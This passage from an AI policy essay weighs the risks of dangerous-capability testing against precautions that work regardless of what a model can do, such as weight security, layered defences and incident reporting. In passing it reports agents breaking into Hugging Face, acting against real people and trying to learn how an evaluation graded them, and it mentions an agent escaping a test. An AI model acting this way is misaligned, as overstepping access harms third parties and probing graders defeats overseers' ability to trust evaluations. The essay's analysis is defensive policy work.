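They count much less against the weak claim, as recent events show. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating models, as opposed to using them widely.

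Institutions' slowness to adopt AI offers little protection against an accident during development. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone having to adopt them first. When a model can act on its own, its capabilities can lead to harm more directly, so knowing what it can do matters more.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own approach also depends on knowledge of capabilities. They want society to identify specific risks and build defences against each. They now treat cyberattack as urgent because people have observed that agents can carry it out by themselves. With Bommasani, they plan to keep testing how well agents do long, messy tasks such as original AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

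### Looking for dangerous abilities can cause harm

The weak claim is about the value of knowledge once people have it, but getting that knowledge can be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help develop a weapon, evaluators may have to ask it to do part of the work. Testing whether it can attack computer networks requires letting it attack something, and the AI Security Institute's agents ended up acting against real people. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, hundreds of OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face breach were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

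Publishing the results of a search can also help people who want to misuse a system, because the prompts, software or training method that brought out a dangerous ability could show them how to bring it out themselves. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart would let developers keep an assumption secret if publishing it would alert criminals to a new kind of threat.

Tests can also speed up the development of the abilities they measure. Casper and colleagues note that benchmarks guide much of the progress in AI research because researchers try to raise the scores. A developer could use a good test of hacking skill to make a model better at hacking, even if the test's designers only wanted to measure the danger.

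Research meant for defence has a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a tool that finds software flaws for defenders may also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This makes the software safer if its maintainers can repair the flaws before attackers use them. If they can't keep up, finding flaws faster may leave them worse off, at least for a while.

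One reply is that evaluators can search more safely by keeping agents off the internet, publishing their conclusions without the methods, and giving maintainers time to repair a flaw before announcing it. Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which evaluators can test a model without direct access to its weights and the developer doesn't learn exactly which tests they ran. This would make it harder to steal the weights and harder for the developer to train the model to pass the tests.

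Another reply is that other people will search for dangerous abilities anyway. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If evaluators don't look for a dangerous ability in a closed model, criminals may find a similar one in an open model within a year, and nobody will have prepared for it. This argument is strong for abilities that attackers would probably discover by themselves, but weaker for those that take rare expertise or a very large budget to bring out, because the evaluators may be the only people who would have found them.

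This objection is therefore the only one that limits both the weak claim and the strong one. Better knowledge improves decisions, but it isn't always worth the risk of getting it. Before running a hazardous test, evaluators should ask whether any likely result would change what they do. If a developer will apply its strictest safeguards whatever the outcome, testing how well its model designs dangerous pathogens adds risk and may contribute little to safety.

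### Precautions that work whatever a model can do

Some precautions are worth taking before anyone knows what a model can do. The roundtable on company policies at Bletchley called better cybersecurity a foundational measure for all frontier developers. Protecting a model's weights prevents thieves from using any of the model's capabilities, including those that nobody has discovered. Waiting for test results would be a mistake, because parts of the work are slow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some security improvements quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

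People whom a model might harm can also prepare. An organisation can protect itself against cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login, dividing its network so that an intruder can't reach everything, and keeping backups offline. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile vaccines and other medicines. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, so they are useful even if models never develop the feared abilities.

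Several imperfect measures can together provide good protection. If three independent measures each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three. The report compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which prevents every infection. In practice the measures are rarely independent, because an attacker good enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next.

The report found little concrete research on how well such measures work against AI-related harm, and the right choice of measures varies with local conditions. The case for them rests mainly on experience with older threats, such as ordinary cyberattacks and disease outbreaks.

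Developers can also take some precautions before a model is finished. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers filtered texts about biological hazards out of the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning abilities related to these hazards through later fine-tuning as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. The researchers had to know which subject was dangerous, but not how much of it the model would have learned. It is still unclear which other abilities this works for.

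Incident reporting is useful regardless of what a model can do because nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare it to aviation, where competing manufacturers pool accident data. A developer that learns how a rival's agent escaped from a test can check its own systems for the same weakness. Reports can also reveal problems that no evaluator thought to test for. For example, researchers found that posts about emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on one online forum nearly six months before mainstream journalists covered the problem.

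Deciding how much to spend on these precautions still requires some knowledge of what AI systems can do. Protecting a model's weights from a hostile government costs far more than protecting them from ordinary criminals, and a developer can't tell which level of protection is worth paying for without some idea of what a thief could do with the model. A government likewise needs this knowledge to divide its budget between vaccines, network security and everything else.

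Avoidable incidents show most clearly why developers need to act before they fully understand capabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They think the main obstacle may not be a lack of science, and call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use these methods.

OpenAI, for example, could have prevented the breach at Hugging Face with safeguards it already had, but it had underestimated the model. If OpenAI had better understood what the model could do, it would probably have used those safeguards, as the weak claim predicts. But a rule requiring them for every new model from the start would have worked without that understanding.
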